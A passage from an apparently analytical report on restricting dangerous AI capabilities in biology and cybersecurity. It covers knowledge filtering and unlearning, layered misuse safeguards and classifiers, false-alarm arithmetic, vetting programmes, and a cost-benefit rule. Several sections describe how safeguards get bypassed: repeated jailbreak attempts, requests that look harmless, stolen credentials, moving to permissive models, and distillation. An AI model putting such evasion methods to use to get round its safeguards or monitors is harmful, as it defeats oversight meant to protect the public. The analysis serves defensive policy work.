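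Roland and colleagues tested a later version of the idea on subjects closer to dangerous knowledge. They trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rarely used programming language that stood in for specialised code. They added a separate module to the model for each subject. They found that deleting a module removed the model's knowledge of that subject nearly as well as never training on it, and general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model.

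The clearest published figures come from their smaller experiment on children's stories, where they removed story topics instead of scientific subjects. With the modules, the compute ratio was 0.94 on general stories and 0.95 on the topics they kept, compared with 0.96 on both for models trained on filtered data. On one removed topic, the ratio was 0.61 with the modules and 0.65 with filtering. The two methods are almost equally good by this measure, but neither brings the ratio for the removed topic close to zero. All the stories use similar language, so a model can probably predict an unfamiliar topic fairly well from the others.

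The modules' main advantage is that they require fewer training runs: a developer can get 16 models from a single run by switching four modules on or off, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each model. Roland and colleagues got similar results by training a model on filtered data and then adding small removable components for the missing subjects, but those components worked less well when several were active at once. When half the training data had no labels, the modules isolated the subjects better than filtering did. The labels were missing at random, though, and a real classifier is more likely to miss unusual or borderline cases.

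Relative to an ordinary model of the same size, the performance gap between having a subject and lacking it widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In absolute terms, larger models were still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the research as preliminary and notes that the company has not used the method in any Claude model.

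### Unlearning after training

Removing knowledge from a finished large model would be much cheaper than training it again. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP in 2024, trains the finished model a little more. This extra training aims to push the model's internal activity towards a random pattern when it reads hazardous text, without changing its activity on harmless text.

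Removing dangerous knowledge without losing useful knowledge is hard when the model represents hazardous and harmless text in similar ways. A question about defending a network, for example, uses much of the same vocabulary and reasoning as one about attacking it. In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) argues that RMU and similar unlearning methods therefore damage legitimate knowledge closely related to what they are meant to remove.

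His own method tries to protect that knowledge mathematically. It first runs harmless questions through the model, each chosen to match a hazardous one. It then finds the main directions of the model's internal activity on the harmless questions, enough to account for 95% of the activity. Finally, it changes the model only in ways that have no effect along those directions. If *P* is the operation that removes the protected directions from an activity pattern *h*, and Δ*W* is the change that unlearning would otherwise make, the model applies:

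new output = *Wh* + Δ*W*(*Ph*)

When *h* lies entirely within the protected directions, *Ph* is zero and the output doesn't change. In the layers Ronchetti altered, the protected directions took up only about 8% of the dimensions, which left most dimensions free for changes.

He tested two versions on four open-weight models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. One version trains the model on hazardous text, and the other calculates the changes directly. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's computer-security questions and on MMLU.

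| Model | Test | Before | After training version | After direct version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Hazardous cyber | 41.1% | 40.6% | 39.1% |
| | General | 57.1% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Hazardous cyber | 49.3% | 48.0% | 48.2% |
| | General | 73.9% | 72.9% | 73.2% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hazardous cyber | 42.7% | 42.1% | 41.6% |
| | General | 58.0% | 58.2% | 57.3% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | Hazardous cyber | 38.4% | 28.1% | 31.5% |
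| | General | 52.4% | 32.3% | 41.1% |

Hazardous knowledge hardly fell in three of the models. It fell a lot only in Granite, where general knowledge fell too. Counting only the score above the 25% expected from guessing, the training version removed about 77% of Granite's score on the hazardous questions and 73% of its general score, which is closer to damaging the whole model than to removing one subject.

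The method did change which requests some models answered. The share of hazardous requests that Qwen answered fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, while it still answered all the matching harmless ones. SmolLM3 almost never refused hazardous requests beforehand, and the method did not change that. Ronchetti concludes that the method mostly steers models towards refusing and does not erase the facts. He also reports nearly 100% accuracy on harmless questions, but this measures only whether a model answered, not whether those answers were correct, so it cannot show that legitimate knowledge survived.

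These results are a weak basis for judging unlearning in general. The models were small, the method changed only some of the parameters in the last quarter of their layers, and Ronchetti did not compare it with RMU.

### Where the cost falls

A general test can hide serious damage to one subject. MMLU, for example, covers 57 subjects, including virology. Suppose each subject had the same number of questions, and a filter reduced a model's virology score from 75% to 25%, the level of guessing, without changing its other scores. The overall score would fall by less than one percentage point (50 ÷ 57 ≈ 0.9). A developer could report that general performance had hardly changed, although the model had become much less useful to virologists.

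It is therefore more informative to test neighbouring subjects separately, as several of the studies did.

| Study and method | Removed | Neighbouring subjects | Effect on neighbours | Effect on everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, documents | CBRN weapons | Chemistry and biology | No significant drop | No significant drop |
| Rathi and Radford, tokens | Medicine | Biology | Slightly worse | No noticeable change |
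| Shilov and colleagues, narrow filter | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Worse | Slightly better |
| Shilov and colleagues, broad filter | Biology and its neighbours | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Worst | Slightly better |
| Shilov and colleagues, deletion | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Between the two filters | Slightly worse |

Filtering improved the models' general knowledge in the Wikipedia experiment because they trained on other articles in the time saved. Anthropic's result looks better than the others, but its filter also removed the smallest amount of hazardous knowledge. When Chen and colleagues made their filters stricter, performance fell most in chemistry and biology.

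Filtering a subject out of the training data can make a model worse at neighbouring subjects for two reasons. The filter may remove harmless articles by mistake, and a more accurate filter would prevent some of these mistakes. The removed text may also teach things that the neighbouring subjects need, and a more accurate filter would not prevent that loss. In the Wikipedia experiment, the narrow filter kept every article labelled as medicine or chemistry, but the model still got worse at those subjects because it was not trained on the biology articles.

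Removing a narrower range of knowledge would probably cause a smaller loss of useful knowledge. Biology is a large part of what a doctor needs to know, but details of how to make one pathogen more dangerous are useful to far fewer people. None of the studies in the table measured the loss in a field as close to the dangerous knowledge as vaccine research. Chen and colleagues' result for chemistry and biology averages the two subjects, so it could hide a large loss in virology.

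### Why biology may be easier to separate than computer attacks

A fact about a particular pathogen appears in relatively few documents, so if a filter removes those documents, the model has few other places to learn it. Rathi and Radford's results support this for factual subjects, since their models lost nearly all their measurable medical knowledge but kept their scores in most other fields.

Skill at computer attacks depends much more on ordinary abilities. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to read code, work out what it does and test its guesses. It can learn all this from the same code it learns to fix bugs from. If a developer filtered only articles about attacks out of the training data, much of the skill would probably remain. Filtering out ordinary programming material would ruin one of the model's most valuable uses. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and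 colleagues, 2025) uses coding as its example of how limiting a dangerous ability can conflict with a developer's commercial aims.

Researchers have hardly tested this difference. Roland and colleagues used scientific papers as the cybersecurity text in their experiment. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting such papers, but it kept the programming skills it had learned from general code, and nobody tested whether it could still carry out an attack. Their result for Lisp shows that a model can lose much of its knowledge of one rare programming language, which is different from losing an ability that works in every language. They also averaged their main results across subjects, so those results don't show whether cybersecurity knowledge was harder to remove than virology knowledge.

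In Ronchetti's experiment, the model lost general knowledge along with hazardous knowledge, as would be expected if knowledge of computer security were closely connected to everything else the model knows. But his method might have worked just as badly on biology, which he did not test in the same way. He also used multiple-choice questions about facts, and a model can know facts about security without being able to break into a network.

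A better experiment would train one model without text on computer attacks and another with it, then have both attack the same simulated networks and do the same ordinary programming tasks. If the filtered model wrote good software but could no longer complete the attacks, the attack skill would be separable from ordinary programming. If it could still complete them, developers would have to rely on limiting who can use the model and for what. The experiment would need larger models than those in most of these studies, because small models could not complete the attacks even if trained on the attack text.

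Biology tasks also require more than facts. Some involve coding, and help with planning or troubleshooting an experiment depends partly on general reasoning. Filters select text by subject, but the evidence so far suggests that uplift depends more on the kind of task. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a similar problem with their classifier. It finds text about a subject, which is not always the text that makes a model good at that subject. Removing facts about pathogens could therefore lower a model's score on factual questions much more than it reduces the help a novice gets with practical work.

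### What removal leaves in place

A model can still use information about a subject it has never learned. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information when a search tool or a user supplied it. Models need the same ability to summarise a new scientific paper, so a developer can't remove it without making the model much less useful.

How much protection remains depends on who has to find the information. If a novice has to find the right paper first, the task is still difficult with a filtered model. Zhang and colleagues' virology exercise suggests that much of the help models give may be in finding the paper. But a filtered model that can search the web might find the paper itself, and filtering would then protect much less.

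Further training can also restore removed knowledge, though in these experiments this usually took more effort after filtering than after unlearning. Both problems are most serious for open-weight models, because the developer cannot control what people do with them. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the filtering study, argues that suppressing knowledge after training can only plausibly work when people use the model through a service the developer monitors. O'Brien has since written that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models either, and that he worries companies treat it as a robust solution.

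When people can use a model only through its developer's service, filtering may make other safeguards more effective. Rathi and Radford suggest, but have not tested, that a model without the relevant knowledge would have to reason at greater length about a dangerous request, which would give monitoring systems more text to examine.

These results may also not hold for much larger models. The largest model of published size in these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and leading models are far more capable. Filtering worked better on larger models in the studies by Rathi and Radford and by Roland and colleagues. But Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. Such a model might also infer some missing facts from the general science it still knows.

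None of these experiments measured uplift. A trial could give novices web search and assign them to a filtered model, an unfiltered model or no model. If the novices with the filtered model did no better than those without a model on hazardous tasks, but as well as those with the unfiltered model on ordinary biology, filtering would have removed the dangerous help and kept the useful help. If both models helped equally with the hazardous tasks, filtering would have lowered the model's test scores without reducing what people could do with it.

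## Can access be restricted by domain or by user instead?

If a developer can't remove a dangerous ability from a model without losing useful ones, it can leave the ability in and limit its use. It can block certain subjects for everyone, then relax the block for people it has vetted. This works only on a service the developer controls, not for open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed models.

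### How a request passes the safeguards

Every safeguard sometimes fails, so developers use several. Against computer attacks, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three: refusals that the company trains into the model, classifiers that look for misuse, and a later search for abuse. A request goes through roughly these steps, though companies differ in the details:

1. The service identifies the account and applies the rules for it. A vetted user may face fewer restrictions than usual, and a user the developer considers risky may face more.
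2. A classifier, which is a separate and usually smaller program, checks whether the request falls into a restricted category. Some classifiers also examine the model's internal activity.
3. The model answers or refuses. Its training may lead it to refuse a request that the classifier let through.
4. A classifier checks the answer.
5. If a classifier flags the request or the answer, the service blocks it, pauses the task or passes the request to a weaker model.
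6. The developer later looks for suspicious patterns across conversations and can restrict or ban the account.

Reviewing a user's conversations as a whole can reveal a purpose that a single request doesn't. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a user in Russia who was buying goods for civilian and military customers. Requests for price quotes and lists of suppliers looked ordinary one at a time, but the purpose was much clearer from the full conversations.

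OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model on cyber requests designed to get around its refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If a classifier caught 95% of the requests that Astra failed to refuse, only about 0.4% would get past both. But a request that looks harmless enough to get past the model may also get past the classifier. If the classifier caught only half of them, more than 4% would get through. We can therefore learn little about how well the whole system works from the refusal rate alone.

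Small failure rates also add up when people keep trying. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers with ten attempts could still get past the safeguards of 2025 models about half the time. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 7% per attempt would produce that result. Developers therefore need to detect repeated attempts as well as block individual ones.

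### Different limits in different domains

Developers set separate thresholds for separate domains, and a model can cross one without crossing the others. Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can do either of two things:

- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help
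- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

Anthropic assesses chemical and biological risks under its Responsible Scaling Policy and cyber risks under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model did not reach the next chemical and biological risk tier and stayed in the lower category for cyber risk. Anthropic still restricts the model's use in biology and cybersecurity.

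In biology, Anthropic justifies this partly by uncertainty about what its models can do. Its misuse report says that tests clearly showed its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that the evidence for current models is no longer clear. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), also from Anthropic, claims that Fable 5 could give such a user significant uplift. Anthropic bases this claim on its own capability assessments, which are weaker evidence than an uplift trial.

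Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier flags a question, the service passes it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic deliberately made the classifier too broad, so that it would also flag questions that were very likely harmless. Anthropic says waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

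In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. Fable 5 can now answer more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, can look for software flaws but can't write programs that exploit them.

Each of these limits covers only part of a domain. The cyber rule separates two kinds of task, and the biology rule separates everyday questions from professional research. This approach makes sense if uplift depends mainly on the kind of task, as the evidence so far suggests. It still requires judging which tasks matter most, because finding a flaw is also the first step in many attacks.

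Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but Mythos is only for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The table shows how Anthropic and OpenAI have combined limits on subjects with limits on users.

| Model or service | What most users can't get | Who can get more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | The most advanced cyber functions | A small group of testers at first, then defenders in OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme |
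| OpenAI's life-science services | Some dual-use help with research | Selected institutions with a service agreement |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, cyber | Writing exploits, testing systems by attacking them, and searching compiled programs for flaws | Security professionals in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, biology | Life-science research and development | Scientists in Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program |

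On 6 October 2026, Anthropic replaced the single level of access in its cyber programme with three. By late November, it had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are again one model with two sets of safeguards.

Passing questions to a weaker model reduces the help a user gets only if that model is much weaker or has its own safeguards. The difference in capability can disappear quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that without safeguards, Opus 5.5, which is not in the restricted Mythos class, scored higher than Mythos 5.1 on two cybersecurity tests (67.6% against 61.7%, and 81.3% against 78.3%) and on a protein-design test (82.6% against 79.1%). Anthropic also limits what Opus models will do in cybersecurity, and its vetting programme covers Opus 5.5.

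### Why false alarms outnumber real ones

When misuse is rare, most of the requests a classifier flags are harmless, even if the classifier is accurate. Suppose 1 in 100,000 requests is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful and the classifier catches 95 of them. It also flags about 50,000 harmless requests, or about 526 for each harmful one it catches.

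In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless requests it flags, then:

false alarms per true alarm = *f* × (1 − *p*) ÷ (*c* × *p*)

If the filter caught every harmful request, the number of harmless requests flagged for each harmful one caught would fall only from 526 to 500. If it flagged 0.05% of harmless requests instead of 0.5%, that number would fall from 526 to 53.

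Developers can also reduce false alarms by applying the classifier to fewer requests. Suppose 1% of the requests concern biology and these include all the harmful ones. A developer who could identify the biology requests perfectly would need to check only those 100,000.

| Requests checked | Harmless requests wrongly flagged | False alarms | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million | 0.5% | 50,000 | 526 |
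| 100,000 on biology | 0.5% | 500 | 5 |
| 100,000 on biology | 5% | 5,000 | 53 |

The last row is probably more realistic than the second. Harmless biology questions resemble harmful ones much more than recipe requests do, so a classifier will make more mistakes with them. Narrow targeting still reduces false alarms by 90% in this example, but it blocks 5% of biologists' harmless requests, compared with 0.5% when the classifier checked everything. The false-positive rate across all requests is only 0.05%, so a developer could report a very low figure while frustrating biologists every day.

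Developers can also wait for several flags before acting against an account. Suppose that 10 million people send 20 requests each, and that 100 of them send only harmful requests. With the original classifier, reviewing every account with at least three flags would catch nearly all 100. It would also catch about 1,300 innocent people, or 13 for each harmful user.

That calculation assumes that false alarms fall at random, but in practice they would keep affecting the same people, because a virologist, for example, asks about viruses every day. Suppose the classifier flags 20% of harmless requests from the 1% of users who are specialists, and about 0.3% of harmless requests from everyone else. The average is still 0.5%, but the same rule now catches about 80,000 innocent people, nearly all of them specialists.

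This gives developers a good reason to offer trusted access, which lets vetted users do things that are blocked for everyone else. If the developer could vet all the specialists and exempt them from the rule, only about 300 innocent people would have three or more flags, which is about three innocent people for each harmful user. The benefit depends on harmful users failing the vetting.

### What the restrictions cost legitimate users

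Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that their safeguards block legitimate work, but their announcements don't give the share of harmless requests affected. Anthropic reports that its August update reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. That could be a drop from 20% of harmless questions to 3%, or from 2% to 0.3%.

If Fable 5's launch policy passed nearly all biology questions to the weaker model, an 85% cut would leave roughly 15% of them, or one in seven, still being passed on. Some of those would be research questions that Anthropic means to block, so the 15% is not a false-positive rate. Anthropic's later announcement applies the 85% only to harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. On that reading, the share of all biology questions still passed on would be higher.

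Anthropic reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session among people who use Fable 5.1 for programming, and presents this as a reduction in false positives. Part of the reduction comes from Anthropic's decision to let people search for software flaws, so the figure doesn't show how much more accurate the classifier has become.

Comparing Fable with Mythos gives a more direct measure, because they differ only in their safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The safeguards therefore seem to have lowered Fable's score by about 5 points, or 8%, though some of the gap could be random variation. When the safeguards intervened, a weaker model took over and may have solved some of the tasks, so the safeguards could have affected a larger share of tasks than the gap in scores. On a test of scientific computing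 tasks, the gap between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 was only 0.7 points. The two tests are too different to tell whether the safeguards lowered performance less in version 5.2 than in 5.1.

Average scores are a poor guide to what the most affected people lose. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would pass questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an older model. Anthropic said in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. OpenAI acknowledges in *Path to Astra* that its checks may slow or stop legitimate security work, as well as tasks that don't seem related to security. Companies have little reason to exaggerate such problems, so these admissions are credible, but they don't show how much work people lost or how often the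 older model was good enough.

For a time, Anthropic could use its models for research that it blocked for customers. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presented results from its Mythos and Opus models while its most capable model still blocked life-science research tasks. The company also plans to develop drugs, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, so it may have to decide whether to give its best tools to competing scientists. Its restrictions may still be justified, but this is a reason for someone outside the company to check how it applies them.

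### Can vetting tell who is safe?

Anthropic's misuse report describes five cases in which scientists used its models for biological research that could also support weapons development. All five involved attempts to get around Anthropic's ban on use from certain countries. Some of the work had links to state or military institutions. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld the scientists' names and countries partly because it was unsure of their aims.

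The classifiers worked very differently from case to case:

- In one case, they blocked requests for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous.
- In another, they confined weeks of work on bird flu to Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that those models gave mostly clerical help.
- In a third, Opus 5 wrote a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to make a virus weaker.
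- In the other two, they let most of the work on toxins through. Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, whereas these were experts working on new compounds that could also become medicines.

Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably tell what an expert intends, and that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. The cases support the first conclusion well, because the same research could lead to a treatment or a weapon, but they are weaker evidence that vetting would solve the problem. At least one of the scientists worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional setting, and the company doesn't know what any of them intended. Vetting might have excluded them because of their country or employer, but that is different from identifying dangerous intentions.

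An honest scientist may not know the purpose of their own project. Anthropic cites the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Checking such a person's qualifications and sincerity would reveal nothing wrong. A developer would have to investigate the institution, its funders and its other work, which is much harder than checking a name and an employer.

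Judging people by their institutions also excludes many harmless projects. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's judgement of the more worrying ones without the names and details, and Business Standard notes that the company's findings met some scepticism.

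People the developer never vetted can end up using even a well-vetted account. The misuse report describes attackers who stole a company's access credentials and used them for about three weeks. It also describes an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. A developer therefore has to keep checking how an account is used after approving it. For Mythos models, Anthropic keeps 30 days of data for safety monitoring by default, though some customers with existing zero-retention agreements can keep those agreements.

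Vetted users may also be more capable of causing harm. A trained biologist or security expert needs less help than a novice and gets a model with fewer restrictions. If vetted users were a tenth as likely to attempt misuse but 20 times as likely to succeed when they tried, the risk per user would double. Most uplift trials have studied novices, so there is little evidence on how much more likely vetted users are to succeed.

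One way to limit the harm from vetting mistakes is to keep some restrictions on all users, including approved ones. In an earlier version of its cyber rules for Opus and Sonnet models, Anthropic distinguished between dual-use work, such as exploiting a flaw to test a system, and activities with almost no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware. Security professionals could apply to do dual-use work, but the standard application could not unlock the other activities. Life scientists who get Mythos 5.1 likewise receive more freedom only for professional research and development, and the other safeguards stay on.

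The most determined users can also go elsewhere. After Anthropic banned the accounts in the first biology case, the operator of the platform behind them regained access within days and also began sending biology questions to another company's more permissive model. Specialised biological models are another option. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report a warning from university researchers that developers often release such models without basic safety assessments.

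Competitors can also copy some of a restricted model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. Anthropic says its research shows that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the answers contain little about those subjects, because it improves general reasoning. If so, blocking answers on dangerous subjects won't fully stop dangerous abilities from spreading. Anthropic gives no figures for this effect in its misuse report, and it has a strong commercial interest in preventing competitors from copying its models.

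### Who is left out

Vetting favours people whose employers can vouch for them. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things, before granting access. These are reasonable conditions for dangerous research, but a small laboratory may do safe and useful work without an agreement or the staff to document its controls. Students and independent researchers would find it even harder to qualify.

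Anthropic's cyber programme is open to people on individual paid plans, which makes it easier for independent security researchers to apply, but it excludes people on the free plan. Many open-source projects depend on volunteers, who need to find flaws in their software as much as large companies do but may be less able to pay or prove their credentials.

Access can also depend on location. Anthropic first offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations, and said it was working with the American government to expand access to other countries. Anthropic's restrictions by country also affect scientists with no link to weapons research. A vaccine researcher in an excluded country can't qualify by showing that a project is safe, even if the disease being studied is most common there.

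Governments could help researchers who are unlikely to get access from companies. In autumn 2026, the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up medical research and prevent AI from helping people build biological weapons. The Hindustan Times reports that the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind plans to give the lab trusted access to advanced Gemini models and specialised science models. How far this widens access depends on whether universities and small firms outside the lab can use those models too.

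## When is it worth restricting a capability?

A restriction on a dangerous capability also blocks some legitimate work, and people who mean harm may find the same help elsewhere. A simple rule weighs these drawbacks against the harm that the restriction prevents. It is worth restricting a capability if:

*r*(1 − *s*)*H* > *cB*

The terms are:

- *r*, the share of harmful uplift that the restriction blocks
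- *s*, the share of the blocked uplift that people regain from substitutes, such as another company's model
- *H*, the expected harm from the uplift if nobody restricts it
- *c*, the share of beneficial uplift that legitimate users lose
- *B*, the value of the beneficial uplift, in the same units as *H*.

*H* is the harm the model adds to what people would have done without it. If the number of attempts stays the same, *H* is that number times the increase in the chance of success times the average harm from a success. If the model also leads more people to try, *H* is larger.

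Suppose a restriction blocks 80% of the harmful uplift, and people regain half of that from substitutes. The restriction then prevents 40% of the harm (0.8 × 0.5). If it also removes 2% of the benefit, it is worthwhile when the harm, *H*, exceeds 5% of the benefit, *B*. If it removes 40% of the benefit, it is worthwhile only when *H* exceeds *B*. The table shows how the break-even point moves as substitutes improve.

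| Share regained from substitutes | Restriction costs 2% of the benefit | Restriction costs 40% of the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | *H* above 0.025*B* | *H* above 0.5*B* |
| 50% | *H* above 0.05*B* | *H* above *B* |
| 90% | *H* above 0.25*B* | *H* above 5*B* |

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, propose a similar test. They multiply a "Value Ratio", the harm from misuse divided by the value of legitimate use, by a "Targetedness Ratio", which measures how much more an intervention reduces misuse than use. (Their verbal definition of the second ratio is upside down, but their formula is consistent with the rest of the paper.) The rule above can take the same form:

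(*H* ÷ *B*) × (*r*(1 − *s*) ÷ *c*) > 1

The main difference is that Anderljung and Hazell have no separate term for substitutes, which matter more now that good open-weight models are available.

Anderljung and Hazell argue that restricting capabilities makes most sense when other measures don't work well enough, the potential harm is large, and a well-targeted restriction exists. Nuclear weapons meet the first two conditions, since they are very hard to defend against once somebody has them. For most crimes, societies rely instead on catching and punishing offenders. Anderljung and Hazell think later measures are usually better targeted, because by then more is known about what a person is doing.

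### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up harms and benefits regardless of who receives them. Most of the benefit goes to a model's users and its developer, while the victims of a pandemic may never have used the model. A developer that considered only its own interests would therefore restrict too little. Restriction also harms some outsiders, such as patients who wait longer for a treatment because researchers lost access to a tool.

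*H* is also extremely uncertain. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), a podcast about the institute's new biosecurity strategy, describes the strategy's focus as events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which killed about 7 million people by confirmed counts. If a model's uplift raised the yearly chance of an event with 70 million deaths by one in 10,000, the expected harm would be 7,000 deaths a year. If the increase were one in a million, it would be 70. No uplift trial is large enough to tell these apart. Someone who found the two estimates equally plausible would expect about 3,500 deaths a year, nearly all of them from the higher estimate, so the decision depends on how plausible one finds the higher estimate.

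A developer can loosen a restriction later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology classifier, but cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them. This is a reason for caution about releasing weights when the evidence is poor. It is a weaker reason to keep a restriction in place for years, since legitimate users lose something every day it lasts.

Building a precise restriction costs money even if it blocks nobody by mistake. Anderljung and Hazell argue that very large potential harms justify spending more on precision. They also point out that stopping misuse can make a technology more useful to everyone else, citing an estimate that people would receive 300 times as much spam if email companies did nothing about it.

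### Three patterns of uplift

Even if a model gave the same uplift in every domain, raising every success rate by ten percentage points, some restrictions would be far more worthwhile than others. If 10,000 people a year tried a simple fraud that costs victims $5,000 each time, the model would add 1,000 successes and $5 million of harm. If ten people a year tried something that would cause $10 billion of damage, the model would add one success and $10 billion of harm, 2,000 times as much. Uniform uplift would therefore remove one reason for singling out a domain, but not the stronger reason, which is that some domains are much more dangerous than others.

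How much a model helps in different domains is also weak evidence of how much useful capability a restriction would remove, because a model can help equally with two subjects whether or not its developer could remove one and keep the other.

The case for restriction is strongest when uplift comes from specialised knowledge that a developer can separate from the rest. Detailed facts about dangerous pathogens are probably the best example, though the experiments on removing them have used small models. If the restriction removes only 2% of the benefit, it can be worthwhile even when *H* is much smaller than *B*. But that 2% can include most of the benefit to virologists, some of whose work protects people from the same diseases. If the restriction delays a vaccine, the value lost through that delay has to count in full.

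Uplift that rests on general skill is harder to restrict. To remove a model's ability to attack computers, a developer might have to remove much of its ability to program. Anterola and colleagues estimated that public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would cause about $68 billion a year in extra cyber harm. If that were right, and *r* and *s* were 0.8 and 0.5, a restriction would prevent about $27 billion of it. A restriction that lost 40% of the model's benefits would then be worthwhile only if those benefits were worth less than the entire harm of $68 billion a year, while one that lost 2% would be worthwhile for benefits of up to $1.36 trillion. These figures illustrate the rule, but the harm estimate is too rough to show what a developer should do.

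Developers can preserve more of the benefit by restricting some tasks instead of the whole skill, or by giving vetted users full access. Suppose vetting restored three quarters of the lost benefit, so that *c* fell from 40% to 10%, but let some harmful users through, so that *r* fell from 0.8 to 0.7. The restriction would then be worthwhile if *H* exceeded about 0.29*B*, instead of *B*, so in this example vetting helps even though it weakens the restriction.

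### How quickly do substitutes arrive?

Open-weight models are the most important substitutes, because their developers can't monitor them or withdraw them after release. In July 2026, AISI compared two of the best with older closed models on computer-attack tasks:

| Open-weight model | Kind of test | Closed model with similar results | Gap in release dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 separate tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
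| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 separate tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between closed models and the open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The gap seems to have narrowed, but AISI considers its comparison on long attacks weaker evidence because the comparison used few of them. DeepSeek V4-Pro also did worse on the long attack than a closed model released seven months earlier, so the gap depends on the kind of task. AISI adds that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that closed models made in April 2026.

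Price did not limit the open-weight models. A long test run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

If open-weight models lag by a few months, *s* changes over time. Suppose harm would occur evenly through the year after a model's release, and an open-weight model restores all the blocked uplift once it catches up. Over that year, *s* averages 0.67 with a four-month lag, 0.5 with a six-month lag, and 0.17 with a ten-month lag. With *r* at 0.8, the restriction prevents 27% of the year's harm if the lag is four months and 67% if it is ten.

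Restrictions can still be useful after six months. By then the closed developers will probably have released better models, and an open-weight model that matches the best model of six months earlier gives only part of the uplift that the newest one could give. Restricting the newest model remains useful as long as that gap in uplift is large. The restriction on the old model may by then be blocking legitimate users while protecting almost nobody, and its developer should consider lifting it.

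Nobody has published a comparable figure in months for biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber result to other capabilities. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biology, says her team found a few open-weight models "quite comparable" to frontier models, and found their safeguards easy and cheap to remove. This suggests that *s* is already high for some kinds of biological help. But Guerra adds that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack, and her team tested the models' capabilities, not uplift.

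Better estimates would require developers to test open-weight models more thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four evaluation standards the paper proposes, and most met none.

### Judging a model by what it adds

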